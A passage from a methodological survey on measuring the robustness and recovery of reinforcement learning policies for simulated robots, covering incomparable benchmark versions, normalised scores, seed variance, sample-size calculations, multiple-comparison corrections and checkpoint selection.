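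The paper also measures stress capacity, which is ecological resilience on a scale from 0 to 1. For each level of stress, the researchers use ratios to compare progress, completion, recovery cost, stability and safety with minimum requirements. They average the worst few ratios and subtract 1 to get a margin. Stress capacity is the highest stress level at which this margin is not negative.

This definition is lenient in two ways. First, it averages the ratios, so a system with ratios of 0.7 and 1.4 passes with an average of 1.05 despite missing one requirement by 30%. Second, failures at lower stresses don't reduce the capacity, so a system that fails at a stress of 0.4 but passes at 0.6 has a capacity of at least 0.6. The survival threshold for walking robots would stop at the first failure.

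The researchers tested whether the scores respond to what they are meant to measure. Physical perturbations raised the average recovery cost from 11.6 to 36.3, a statistically significant change. (The paper's abstract gives the difference as 25.2, but these figures imply 24.7.) Recovery cost also rose with the severity of the stress, with a rank correlation of 0.82, while the margin shrank. The shrinking margin is weaker evidence than it looks, because the margin is calculated partly from recovery cost. The instability score has a different weakness because it relies partly on rewards from a language model acting as a judge.

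The results for five of the ten systems show why success rate is not enough:

| System | Recovery cost (lower is better) | Instability (lower is better) | Stress capacity (higher is better) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 6.5 | 0.239 | 0.50 | 38.5% |
| Reflexion | 57.3 | 0.299 | 0.66 | 56.3% |
| CoPAL | 11.9 | 0.302 | 0.85 | 55.8% |
| AgentEvolver | 19.2 | 0.264 | 0.21 | 48.8% |
| InnerMono | 43.5 | 0.149 | 0.53 | 49.5% |

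Reflexion and CoPAL succeeded about equally often, but Reflexion's recovery cost was almost five times as high. ReAct had the lowest recovery cost of all ten systems but failed most of its tasks. The formula covers only periods that end with a return to acceptable behaviour, so a system that recovers only from easy problems could look efficient.

Improving one score often made another worse. One change that helped a system recover cut its recovery cost from 59.1 to 33.7 but lowered task completion under stress from 89% to 82%. Another, aimed at coping with high stress, raised completion from 83% to 92% but also raised the recovery cost from 36.7 to 99.6. Recovery costs differed widely even between the unmodified versions (59.1 and 36.7), so a recovery cost is hard to interpret without the test conditions.

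### Policies that never degrade or never recover

A policy that keeps working through a disturbance has no recovery time to measure, but leaving such rollouts out of the average penalises robust policies. Suppose policy C loses performance in 10 of 100 rollouts and takes 30 steps to recover each time, while policy D loses performance in all 100 and takes 15 steps. Among the rollouts with a loss, D recovers twice as fast. If a rollout without a loss counts as zero, C averages 3 steps and D averages 15. Comparing only the rollouts with a loss is also uneven because C loses performance only in the rollouts that are hardest for it. Reporting the share of rollouts with a loss alongside the recovery time avoids both problems.

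Averaging recovery curves can hide rollouts that never recover. If half the robots return to a performance of 100 and half stay at 20, the average settles at 60, a level at which no robot performs. *Primitive Subspaces Mediate Few-Shot Transfer in VLAs* (2026), which studies robots that act on camera images and language instructions, instead records a recovery time for each rollout. The disturbances shift the gripper by up to 5 millimetres, move the object by up to 3 millimetres or apply a brief force. The policy counts as recovered as soon as its chosen action is within 1.5 standard deviations of its undisturbed behaviour. This band is wider for a policy whose normal behaviour is erratic, and entering it once does not show that the robot will stay there.

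They plot the results as Kaplan–Meier curves, which are used in medical statistics to estimate how many cases remain unresolved over time. The method can handle censored cases, in which the recording stopped before the recovery was complete. But the researchers also treat a rollout as censored if it fails within half a second of the disturbance, although a failure is not an incomplete recording of a recovery, and they exclude censored rollouts from the median recovery time. If six rollouts recover after 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 seconds and four fail, the median is 3.5 seconds when the failures are excluded and 5.5 seconds when they are counted as never recovering.

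### Disturbances that do not end

A four-legged robot that permanently loses a motor may be unable to return to its old performance. Suppose its speed falls from 100 to 30 and then settles at 65. Measured against the old speed, the robot never recovers, and the area lost grows by 35 with every further step, so a test ten times as long gives roughly ten times the loss. But if the best possible policy for the damaged robot reaches 70, the robot's final speed is 93% of what is achievable. A tester can estimate that limit by training a new policy on the damaged robot, although this gives only a lower bound on the best possible performance.

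*Resilient-Native and Intelligent Next-Generation Wireless Systems* (2025) distinguishes elastic systems, which return to their old state, from plastic systems, which adapt to a new one. It measures recovery time for elastic systems. For plastic systems it also measures durability, which is how well the system maintains its performance in the new state. Measuring durability would suit the damaged robot, which might limp at 65 for a minute and then overheat another motor. Li and colleagues' resilience score does not cover such cases, because their test begins after the perturbation has been removed.

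### Recovery by the policy and recovery by retraining

A policy with fixed weights can bring a robot back from a bad state only if its existing rule happens to work there, or if it has a memory from which it can infer what has changed. Retraining changes the rule. A robot that regains its balance in two seconds and a robot that walks again after five million steps of further training have both "recovered", but the second needed somebody to notice the fault and retrain it, and it may have fallen thousands of times during the retraining.

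A recovery time should be reported with its unit (steps, episodes or training updates) and whether the weights changed. For retraining, the amount of new experience and the performance lost while collecting it matter as much as the final performance. Testing the retrained policy under the original conditions is also useful, because a robot that has learned to walk on three legs may walk badly once the fourth is repaired.

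## Why do scores from different papers mean different things?

Two papers can use the same name for a measure of stability, robustness or resilience but choose different perturbations, training conditions, task versions, code or reference points. Running more seeds would not remove the resulting differences in scores, because they are not due to chance.

### Different tests of the same robot

Researchers often test on the one-legged hopper, but rarely in the same way. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2026) and *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) changed its mass and friction, while *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) disturbed its actions. The table compares these tests with one by Chen, Hu and colleagues, whose library of robust algorithms also includes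 a hopper.

| Study | Task | What changes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herremans and colleagues | Hopper-v4 | Torso mass and friction | Average return at each setting |
| *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity* | Hopper-Stand | Mass and friction, or an adversary trained against the finished policy | Average return over the whole sweep, or return against the adversary |
| *Viability of Future Actions* | Hopper-v4 | Uniform random noise on the actions | Share of 100 episodes without breaking a constraint |
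| Chen, Hu and colleagues | Hopper-v5 | Gravity, body shape or motor strength, from 60% to 140% of normal | Normalised return |

Return and safety can move in opposite directions, so the choice of score matters. *Viability of Future Actions* trained policies with different amounts of encouragement to act randomly. More encouragement lowered the return, but the policies broke fewer constraints when noise disturbed their actions. Ranking these policies by return under normal conditions would therefore give the opposite order to ranking them by constraints broken under noise.

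Even a percentage loss can mean different things. *UACER* (2025) reports a "performance degradation" of 33% for the SAC algorithm on the Hopper-Hop task. This number comes from an analysis of training stability, so it isn't comparable to the percentage of return that a trained policy loses on a slippery floor.

Units cause similar problems. Chen, Hu and colleagues test the hopper with three kinds of random sensor noise, all at a level of 0.10. The first is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.10, and the second is uniform between −0.10 and 0.10, which has a standard deviation of only 0.058. The third is Gaussian but scaled to 10% of each variable's usual spread. An error of 0.10 in the torso's angle is half the tilt that ends an episode, while the same error in a speed of 2 metres per second is 5%. A delay of "one step" is also ambiguous, since a step lasts 8 milliseconds for the hopper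 and 20 for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot in the same study.

Labels such as "mild" and "severe" don't make scores comparable. At the mildest of Chen, Hu and colleagues' four levels, the hopper's motors have 90% or 110% of their normal strength, while the motors of a robot arm that reaches for a target have 40%. The researchers chose levels separately for each task, so the labels order conditions only within a task. Testing over different ranges can even reverse the ranking of two policies, as with A and B in the perturbation sweep.

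Timing also affects what a score measures, because some perturbations act only during training. A finished policy doesn't use rewards to choose its actions, so Chen, Hu and colleagues corrupt the rewards during training and then test the policy under nominal conditions. Their score for corrupted rewards therefore measures how well training works despite bad feedback, although it has the same scale as their scores for weak motors.

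### Whether the policy trained on the test conditions

A policy trained on slippery floors will usually do better on them than one that was not. Chen, Hu and colleagues compared five methods on the G1 humanoid. Three trained under randomised conditions, including delays of 20 to 60 milliseconds before the robot carried out an action. The other two, ordinary PPO and a method called RAMU, trained only under nominal conditions. One score is the share of episodes in which the robot survives for 20 seconds with delays of 20 to 80 milliseconds. Most of those delays fall within the range used to train the first three methods but were new to PPO and RAMU.

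The other G1 score uses only conditions outside the training ranges. For example, the three methods were trained with body masses between 0.7 and 1.3 times normal, then tested at 1.5 times normal. This is a better test of whether robustness extends to unfamiliar conditions, although 1.5 is still closer to what those three were trained on.

Both kinds of test are valid. An engineer who knows that a robot's delay is about 40 milliseconds should train for that delay and needs a score measured under the training conditions. Someone sending a robot to an unknown site needs a score from conditions it didn't see in training. Comparing papers is misleading when one reports the first kind of score, another reports the second, and a reader treats both as "robustness to delay".

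Some methods instead get extra help at test time. Herremans and colleagues keep a trained policy's network unchanged and have the robot plan before every action, using a learned model of its surroundings and assuming that things will go badly. Performance then fell less when they changed the hopper's mass or friction. Planning requires computation while the robot is moving, so they report how long each decision takes on several kinds of hardware. Such a system may score differently from a policy that reacts immediately because the two have different amounts of time to decide.

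### Base algorithms, tuning and training budgets

Most robust methods modify a standard algorithm, so their scores partly reflect that algorithm. Suppose one method modifies SAC and raises its score under perturbation from 55 to 60, while another modifies PPO and raises its score from 30 to 50. The first method produces the better controller, but the second improves on its base algorithm by four times as much. A paper that compares the first method only with PPO would report a gain of 30 points, 25 of which come from SAC.

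Training budgets often differ too. Chen, Hu and colleagues trained methods based on SAC for 1 million steps and most of those based on PPO for 2 million. They argue that PPO needs more experience to reach a similar stage of learning, and that its 2 million steps on a walking task took half as long as SAC's 1 million (0.8 hours against 1.6). Their argument is reasonable, but no single budget is neutral, because equal steps would favour SAC and equal computing time would favour PPO.

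Two other PPO-based methods, ATLA and ATLA-SA, trained for about 5 million steps. Chen, Hu and colleagues kept this budget because the 2021 paper that introduced the methods had used it, with 2 million steps for ordinary PPO. ATLA-SA then ranked first in the tests of perturbed observations and actions. Besides training against an adversary, it had two and a half times as many training steps as PPO and a form of memory that lets it infer a persistent disturbance. The comparison is a fair reproduction of the original methods, but it can't show how much of ATLA-SA's advantage comes from training against the adversary.

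Tuning can determine whether a robust method beats its base at all. In Chen, Liu and colleagues' experiments with the Ant robot, ordinary PPO had one configuration and the modified version had five, each with a different search radius. At the largest changes in mass and friction, the best of the five scored 4,223 against PPO's 4,005. The average of the five was 3,591, and only two of them beat PPO. Someone who can tune the method on the conditions they care about may get the better result, while someone who picks a setting at random would probably do better with PPO. (Li and colleagues likewise found that one setting often mattered more than the choice of algorithm in multi-agent learning.)

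### Versions of the same task

Two tasks with the same name can reward different behaviour. The hopper in the Gym library earns a point for each step it stays upright, plus a reward for speed. If it slows from 2 metres per second to 1 but survives all 1,000 steps, its return falls from about 3,000 to 2,000, which is 67% of its original value. Without the point for staying upright, the same slowdown would reduce the return from about 2,000 to 1,000, or 50% of its original value.

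DeepMind's Control Suite, another public library, also has a hopper. *Can we hop in general?* (Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton, 2024) lists three important differences from the Gym version: the robot has an extra joint in its torso, the reward per step is always between 0 and 1, and the episode continues after a fall. The highest possible return is therefore 1,000, and the best that Voelcker and colleagues knew of was roughly 500. In Gym, where an expert scores over 3,000, a return of 500 would be poor.

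The algorithms also ranked differently on the two hoppers, so rescaling the scores would not be enough to make them comparable. Voelcker and colleagues trained three algorithms 30 times each: SAC, which learns only from real experience, and MBPO and ALM, which also learn a model of the environment. On the Gym hopper, MBPO and ALM matched or beat SAC. On DeepMind's hopper, SAC struggled but learned something, while the other two earned no reward.

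One possible cause of the reversal is the rule that ends a Gym episode when the robot falls. When a Gym hopper was tested without this rule, MBPO did badly, but SAC and ALM had similar returns to before, so the rule doesn't explain the whole reversal. Learned models can still work on DeepMind's version, since TD-MPC2, which also uses one, does well there.

*Stealing That Free Lunch* (2024) found the same kind of reversal across six Gym tasks and six DeepMind tasks. MBPO is SAC with extra training data from a learned model, and both algorithms used the same networks and hyperparameters. The extra data improved performance dramatically on the Gym tasks but made SAC fail on the DeepMind tasks, where it worked without that data.

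Voelcker and colleagues accept that the two versions have different joints and observations, but argue that an algorithm that is good at making legged robots hop should cope with both. Their experiment shows that the nominal return, on which many robustness scores depend, may not carry over from one version to another. It doesn't directly show that robustness rankings would reverse, because they didn't change mass or friction after training.

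Because DeepMind's episodes continue after a fall, a test of recovery there can also show whether the robot gets up again.

### Details in the code

*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020), by Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, is the standard historical study of omitted details. It found that most of PPO's advantage in reward over an older algorithm, TRPO, came from refinements in the usual PPO code that papers didn't mention or treated as minor, such as rescaling the rewards and gradually lowering the learning rate. Engstrom and colleagues showed this by testing PPO without the refinements and TRPO with them. Researchers had generally credited PPO's advantage to a simple rule that limits how far each update can change the policy, but their comparisons had largely measured differences in code.

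The name of an algorithm doesn't fully identify what a robustness paper tested. Newer papers often publish their code, which helps, but a score can still depend on small choices in the test itself. For example, most simulators clip a policy's actions to a fixed range. Suppose a policy outputs a torque of 1.5, the limit is 1, and an adversary subtracts 0.2. If the code subtracts first, the result is 1.3, which the simulator clips to 1, so the attack has no effect. If the code clips first, the robot receives 0.8. Chen, Hu and colleagues use both orders in different tests and document which order each test uses. Without that information, a reader could conclude that a policy is robust when the attack was simply ineffective.

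Scores also depend on how a policy chooses its actions. *Viability of Future Actions* tests policies by taking the most likely action at each step, while Herremans and colleagues describe their baseline as drawing actions at random from the policy's distribution. Random draws add a disturbance of their own, so the same trained network could get different scores under the two procedures.

Researchers must also decide which copy of the network to test. Chen, Hu and colleagues normally test the last copy from training, but for RFQI they follow that method's original rule and test the best one. Choosing the best copy is an advantage if performance fluctuates near the end of training.

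### The reference points of a normalised score

Normalising a return makes its scale easier to interpret, but the result depends on the reference policies. With reference returns of −20.27 and 3,234.3, a hopper that earns 1,607 has a score of

$$100 \times \frac{1607 - (-20.27)}{3234.3 - (-20.27)} = 50.$$

Suppose another paper uses the same lower reference but takes as its upper reference a policy that earns 2,000. The score becomes

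$$100 \times \frac{1607 - (-20.27)}{2000 - (-20.27)} = 81.$$

The hopper moves in the same way in both papers. Losses are also larger on the second scale. If a weaker motor cuts the return to 800, the score falls by 25 points on the first scale and 40 on the second. A reader can recover the return if the paper gives both references, by taking the score as a percentage of the distance between them and adding the result to the lower reference.

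Averages over several tasks are harder to correct. Suppose method X scores 1,607 on the hopper and 0 on a simulated lunar lander, while method Y scores 900 and 100. Chen, Hu and colleagues use reference scores of −213.9 and 136.9 for the lander.

| | Hopper return | Lander return | Average score, upper hopper reference 3,234.3 | Average score, upper hopper reference 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method X | 1,607 | 0 | 55.5 | 70.8 |
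| Method Y | 900 | 100 | 58.9 | 67.5 |

Whether method X or method Y has the higher average score depends on the upper reference used for the hopper. Lowering that reference widens the differences between hopper scores, so the hopper counts for more in the average.

Even within one study, a score of 100 can represent different levels of skill. In Chen, Hu and colleagues' study, a score of 100 on the hopper task is the return of an expert policy. On a racing game, it is a return of 900, at which researchers consider the task solved. On the lander task, it is the return of a policy trained by one standard algorithm and run under nominal conditions. That policy earned less than 200, so a return of 200 scores 118. A method that scores 60 on the hopper and 80 on the lander is therefore not necessarily better at landing.

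### Dividing by a policy's own return

Some papers avoid external references and divide the change in return by the policy's own nominal return. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* uses

$$\text{relative change} = \frac{J_{\text{attack}} - J_{\text{nominal}}}{J_{\text{nominal}}},$$

where $J_{\text{attack}}$ is the lowest average return under six attacks on the policy's observations. A score of 0 means no loss, and −0.5 means that the policy lost half its return. The results for Ant include ordinary PPO, ARPO, which always trains against the strongest adversary it can find, and BAR-PPO, which trains against a less damaging one. The last column divides every return by the same number, ordinary PPO's nominal return.

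| Policy | Nominal return | Return under the worst attack | Relative change | Return under the worst attack, as a share of PPO's nominal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 5,381 | −3,107 | −1.58 | −58% |
| ARPO | 1,709 | 1,648 | −0.03 | 31% |
| BAR-PPO | 5,024 | 2,825 | −0.44 | 53% |

ARPO has by far the best relative change because its return is low even without an attack. BAR-PPO has a higher return under its worst attack than ARPO has without an attack, so an operator would almost certainly prefer BAR-PPO. The share of PPO's return ranks BAR-PPO higher, which matches that preference.

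Scoring robustness as the percentage of nominal return a policy keeps most favors policies that have barely learned anything. One of Chen, Liu and colleagues' failed Ant policies earned 174 under nominal conditions and 175 under the largest changes in mass and friction, so it kept 100% of its return. Their best policy kept only 60%, but it still earned 4,223 under those changes.

Dividing by the nominal return also becomes unreliable as that return approaches zero. A loss of 50 points is a relative change of −0.05 if the nominal return is 1,000, but −5 if it is 10. If the nominal return is −10, the same loss gives +5, which looks like a fivefold improvement. PPO's score of −1.58 in the table has this problem. The policy seems to have lost more than its entire nominal return, because Ant's return can go below zero. RoAd-RL's scores above 1 for a lander that barely worked come from the same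 kind of division.

### An audit of two papers that test Ant

Two of the papers already mentioned report robustness on a task called Ant, and both build their methods on PPO, but their procedures differ in ways that make their scores hard to compare.

| | Chen, Liu and colleagues | *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Isaac Gym | MuJoCo |
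| Perturbation | Mass and friction of the robot's body | False observations |
| Budget | 0.2 to 1.8 times normal | 0.15 on the observations |
| Choice of the worst case | Lowest average return in a ring of a grid | Lowest average return under six attacks |
| Trained policies per method | 4, averaged | 17, with the median reported |
| Base learner | PPO | PPO |
| Reference | None | The policy's own nominal return |
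| Summary score | Return | Relative change |
| Ordinary PPO, nominal and worst | 6,340 and 4,005 | 5,381 and −3,107 |
| Robust method, nominal and worst | 6,985 and 4,223 | 5,024 and 2,825 |

Both papers print the returns, so their summary scores are easy to convert to percentage losses, but the losses still aren't comparable because the papers test different disturbances. Ordinary PPO lost 37% in Chen, Liu and colleagues' paper, which changed mass and friction. In the paper that introduced BAR-PPO, which attacked observations, BAR-PPO lost 44% and ordinary PPO lost 158%. The attacks on observations were much more damaging than the changes in mass and friction, so the 37% and 44% losses don't show that ordinary PPO is more robust than BAR-PPO, which was designed for robustness.

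Comparing how much each robust method improves on ordinary PPO doesn't solve the problem either. Chen, Liu and colleagues' method raised the worst return by 5%, while BAR-PPO turned a large negative return into a large positive one. But a method has little room to improve on PPO if the perturbation lowers PPO's return only moderately, and the two versions of PPO may also differ in their code and tuning. Even the nominal returns of 6,340 and 5,381 come from different simulators, so they don't show which robot walked better.

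Only comparisons within each paper are therefore valid. BAR-PPO withstood those six attacks much better than ordinary PPO. With its best setting, Chen, Liu and colleagues' method did slightly better than PPO on their grid, but the other settings make this a weaker result. To find out which method is more robust, somebody would have to train both in one simulator, tune them with equal effort, and give both the same two tests. Each could easily turn out to be better at the test it was built for.

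### The dispute over a common score

Many researchers want the field to agree on shared tests and scores. Gu and colleagues, who built a large collection of such tests, call the lack of them "a key bottleneck to progress in robust RL". They point out that researchers often evaluate robust policies in one-off environments that may suit the proposed algorithm too well. Shared tests reduce this risk. Herremans and colleagues, for example, copied their hopper perturbations from a 2017 paper so that nobody could suspect them of picking ones that favored their method.

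Common scores also help engineers choose which algorithms to try. An engineer who can't test 20 algorithms on a new robot can start with the three that did best on a shared test. And if researchers test every new method under the same conditions as the old ones, they can see whether the field is improving.

The case against starts from what an application needs. Voelcker and colleagues distinguish a benchmark, which researchers use to judge methods, from a simulator of a particular machine, which an engineer uses to build a controller. The engineer needs that machine to work and has no reason to care about the hopper. A benchmark helps only if success on it predicts success on other problems, and Voelcker and colleagues argue that researchers seldom check this. If results on one hopper don't predict results on another, they may well not predict results on a warehouse robot.

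A single number also hides a system's strengths and weaknesses. Chen, Hu and colleagues' overall score averages over the settings of each perturbed quantity, then over the quantities in each task, and then over tasks. The hopper has three perturbed quantities with eight settings each, while the reaching arm has two with four each, so one test of the arm counts three times as much as one test of the hopper. The overall score also leaves out sensor noise and delay, which the researchers test separately. In those tests, a delay of one or two steps (8 or 16 milliseconds) reduced the hopper's score by about two-thirds. Nobody could have predicted this from the overall score, and for a real walking robot it might be the most important result in the paper.

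The objections to using a common score to approve a controller for use are strong, but they are much weaker against using one to choose which methods to try. A paper can serve both sides by publishing the return for every condition, along with the settings and reference points. Readers can then calculate the common score and also look up the one condition that matters for a particular machine. They can't look up that condition if the paper publishes only an average.

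## How much of a reported difference is chance?

Even when two methods are tested in the same way, one may score higher by chance. In the best-known demonstration, *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained one algorithm, TRPO, ten times on HalfCheetah with identical settings but different seeds, then averaged the runs in two groups of five. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. A t-test averaged over the whole of training gave a p-value of 0.0016, meaning that a difference at least this large would have a 0.16% probability if the groups were really the same.

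There are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, so one striking split doesn't show how often chance produces such a large difference. To measure this, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (*How Many Random Seeds?*, 2018) took 42 runs of one algorithm and repeatedly drew two groups at random. With five runs per group, a test based on the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the scores, falsely reported a difference about 10% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different spreads, did so only slightly more than 5% of the time.

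A suitable test therefore limits false alarms reasonably well, but only if researchers report all their runs. Henderson and colleagues found that researchers sometimes trained many policies and averaged only the best ones. If scores follow a bell curve, the best five of ten runs average 0.74 standard deviations above the algorithm's true mean. *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (2017) noted that several code libraries included a search for the best seed. *Let's Play Again* (2019) warns that researchers who choose seeds may be making many comparisons without realising it.

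### Training runs and rollouts

Rollouts are cheap and training runs are expensive, so it is tempting to train one policy and test it very thoroughly. This doesn't work for comparing algorithms. If a tester trains $n$ policies and plays $m$ rollouts of each, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{rollout}}^2}{nm},$$

where $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is the standard deviation between the policies' true scores and $\sigma_{\text{rollout}}$ is the standard deviation between rollouts of one policy. More rollouts shrink only the second term.

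Suppose the standard deviation is 10 points between policies trained with the same algorithm and 30 points between rollouts of the same policy. Testing one policy with 900 rollouts then estimates the algorithm's average score with a standard error (the typical error of the average) of about 10 points. Testing ten policies with ten rollouts each reduces this to 4.4 points, with a ninth of the rollouts. Someone who tests only one policy may not notice the problem, because the standard error calculated from the rollouts alone is 1 point, which is correct for that policy but ten times too small for the algorithm.

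In tests of *GzDRL* (2026), a tool for training simulated robots, five training runs with the same seed produced learning curves that coincided, while the curves from five runs with different seeds spread widely. Every policy played the same 20 test episodes, so the spread came from training. Fixing the seed makes an experiment repeatable, but it doesn't show how the algorithm would perform with another seed.

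*Memory or a Clock?* (Reveron-Fonseca, 2026) measured the sources of variation separately. The study trained 60 agents to pick up a red ball on small grid maps, 30 with a memory and 30 without, then replayed every saved policy three times. About ten pairs of runs were enough to detect a 10-point gap in the final success rate. A yes-or-no verdict on whether the agent had learned the task would need about a hundred pairs, because 76% of its variance came from chance in the test episodes. An agent passed if its success rate reached a threshold of at least 75% in two consecutive checks of 32 episodes each. The standard error of one such check is nearly 8 points, so an agent near the threshold passes or fails largely by luck, and more test episodes would make the verdict much more reliable.

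Many rollouts are still the right evidence about one finished controller, such as a robot that a customer has bought.

### How many runs a comparison needs

The usual formula for the number of training runs per method is

$$n = 2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2 \approx 15.7\left(\frac{\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2,$$

where $\Delta$ is the true difference between the methods and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from requiring 80% power, which is the chance of detecting the difference if it exists. A difference of one standard deviation takes about 16 runs per method. Turned round, the formula gives the smallest difference that a given number of runs can reliably detect:

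| Runs per method | Smallest detectable difference, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 |
| 5 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 1.3 |
| 16 | 1.0 |
| 30 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 0.4 |

The formula is slightly optimistic for small samples. With a t-test, five runs can detect only about 2 standard deviations.

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. *What Broke & Why*, the practical guide to training language models, reports a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points between seeds. With that much variation, detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 runs per method, a gain of 3 points takes 44 and a gain of 2 points takes about 99.

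Small experiments also exaggerate the differences they detect. With five runs per method, a measured difference has to reach about 1.2 standard deviations to count as significant. If the true difference is 0.5 standard deviations, the experiment will detect it only about 12% of the time, and the measured difference will then be at least two and a half times the true one.

The standard deviation itself is uncertain, and a small pilot study could easily underestimate it. Colas and colleagues give an example in which 17 runs are needed but a pilot of 5 runs could suggest 7. They recommend at least 20 runs in the pilot and more runs in the main experiment than the formula gives. Few researchers could do this many runs for a large task.

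Nobody appears to have recently audited how many training runs papers report. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) plotted the number of runs in well-known papers over several decades and found that five or fewer had become common after researchers began training neural networks on Atari games. Newer robustness studies range from one trained policy per algorithm and task (RoAd-RL) to 17 per method (the paper that introduced BAR-PPO). The studies with five or fewer could detect only very large differences on a single task.

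### Worst cases and tails

Robustness scores often describe bad outcomes, which are harder to estimate than averages. With 20 episodes, the CVaR for the worst 5% is the return of the worst episode. Even if returns follow a bell curve, estimating this CVaR as precisely as the mean takes about six times as many episodes. Rare disasters make estimation even harder. If falls occur in 2% of episodes, a test of 20 episodes has a 67% chance of including none.

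The minimum over several test conditions has a different problem, because chance pushes it down, as it does the lowest return among many attacks. Suppose a robot's true average return is 1,000 on every floor surface. Its returns have a standard deviation of 300 between rollouts, and the tester plays 25 rollouts per floor, so each floor's average has a standard error of 60. The lowest average will typically be:

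| Floors tested | Lowest average return |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 930 |
| 20 | 888 |
| 100 | 850 |

With 20 floors, the minimum is about 1.9 standard errors too low. Testing on more floors makes the robot look less robust, even though it is equally good on all of them. A worst-case return from 20 conditions is therefore not comparable with one from five, even if the conditions are equally difficult. The error is also larger for a policy with more variable returns. If the standard deviation were 600, the lowest of the 20 averages would typically be 776.

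More rollouts reduce this bias. With 2,500 per floor, the lowest of 20 averages would be only about 11 points too low. Retesting just the lowest-scoring floor with fresh rollouts takes fewer rollouts, but another floor may have a lower true average, so the retest can slightly overstate the worst-case return.

With several training runs, the minimum score also depends on whether the researcher averages the runs before or after taking the minimum. Suppose one policy earns 100 on carpet and 40 on tile, and another earns 40 on carpet and 100 on tile. Averaging first gives 70 on both floors, so the minimum is 70. Taking each policy's minimum first and then averaging gives 40. A customer will own only one of these policies, so 40 is the more relevant number.

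### Summarising results over many tasks

Agarwal and colleagues examined how these problems affect comparisons across many tasks, using Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 games that allows an algorithm only two to three hours of play per game. Most published results on it came from three or five runs. The researchers trained five algorithms 100 times on every game, then drew small samples from these runs to see what a paper with fewer runs might have reported.

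Papers usually reported the median, across games, of an algorithm's average score on each game. This median was a poor summary. Agarwal and colleagues needed about 25 runs to detect a 25% improvement with it, and 100 runs to detect a 10% improvement. It was also biased in small samples. For the algorithm SPR, the expected median with five runs differed from that with 100 runs by 0.03, more than a third of SPR's advantage over a rival. The published scores probably ranked two other algorithms in the wrong order.

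They recommend the interquartile mean instead, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of all the run scores and averages the rest. Suppose eight runs have normalised scores of 0, 10, 30, 50, 60, 140, 150 and 900. The mean is 167.5, mostly because of the run that scored 900. The interquartile mean is the average of 30, 50, 60 and 140, which is 70. If the 900 had been 2,000, the mean would have risen to 305 and the interquartile mean would still be 70. The interquartile mean also needs fewer runs than the median to detect the same improvement.

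Like the IQR, it leaves out bad runs as well as lucky ones, so it is a sensible summary of typical performance. It is a bad choice for supporting a claim about robustness or risk unless the paper also reports CVaR or the individual scores.

Agarwal and colleagues show the uncertainty with stratified bootstrap intervals. For each game, the researcher randomly draws as many runs as there were in the original data, with replacement, and then recalculates the summary. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the recalculated values form the interval. When they checked this method against 200 runs of one algorithm, the intervals were about right with ten or more runs per game but too narrow with three. Every sample includes the same 26 games, so the interval does not cover uncertainty about how the algorithm would do on other games.

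A performance profile shows the whole distribution of scores by plotting, for every possible score, the share of runs that did better. In the example, 50% of the runs scored above 50 and 37.5% scored above 100. An algorithm whose curve is higher everywhere is better by any reasonable summary, but curves often cross. On the full Atari benchmark, IQN's curve seemed to be higher than Rainbow's at scores above twice the human level and lower at scores below that. The left side of a profile is especially useful for measuring robustness because it shows the bad runs that the interquartile mean leaves out.

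Agarwal and colleagues also calculated the probability that a random run of a new method beats a random run of an old one on a random task. On Procgen, a set of 16 games, it was only 50–70% for several published improvements. If scores are normally distributed, 70% corresponds to a difference of about 0.74 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of that size on a single task would take nearly 30 runs per method.

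### Many comparisons at once

A researcher who compares two identical methods under 20 conditions at the 5% level has a 64% chance of finding at least one significant difference, assuming the tests are independent. Robustness studies are particularly prone to these false positives because they test many conditions. Comparing two identical algorithms under all 220 perturbations in Chen, Hu and colleagues' study would produce about 11 significant differences by chance.

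The Bonferroni correction, which Colas and colleagues recommend, divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 20 tests, each p-value would have to be below 0.0025 to count as significant. Detecting a difference of one standard deviation would then take about 30 runs per method instead of 16.

Holm's correction gives the same protection as Bonferroni's and detects more differences. It compares the smallest of $k$ p-values with $0.05/k$, the next with $0.05/(k-1)$, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its limit. For p-values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, Holm's limits are 0.0167, 0.025 and 0.05, so all three are significant. Bonferroni's limit is 0.0167 for all three, so only the first is significant. Reveron-Fonseca used Holm's method and counted a planned test that was never run, which made the correction stricter. For their reliability metrics, Chan and colleagues used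 the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results.

Agarwal and colleagues prefer to avoid significance tests because a sharp line between significant and not significant is easy to misread. An interval conveys more than a test because it shows how large the difference might be. But intervals don't solve the problem of multiple comparisons. Among 220 uncorrected 95% intervals, about 11 will not contain the true value.

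### The last checkpoint or the best one

A checkpoint is a copy of the policy saved during training, and reporting a different one can change the result even if the algorithm stays the same. The uneven training run from the section on stability started at 10, peaked at 90 and had fallen to 30 by its seventh evaluation. If training had stopped there, a paper could have reported 30 from the last checkpoint or 90 from the best one. A steadier method that ended at its peak of 70 would score higher than this run if the last checkpoints were compared, but lower if the best ones were.

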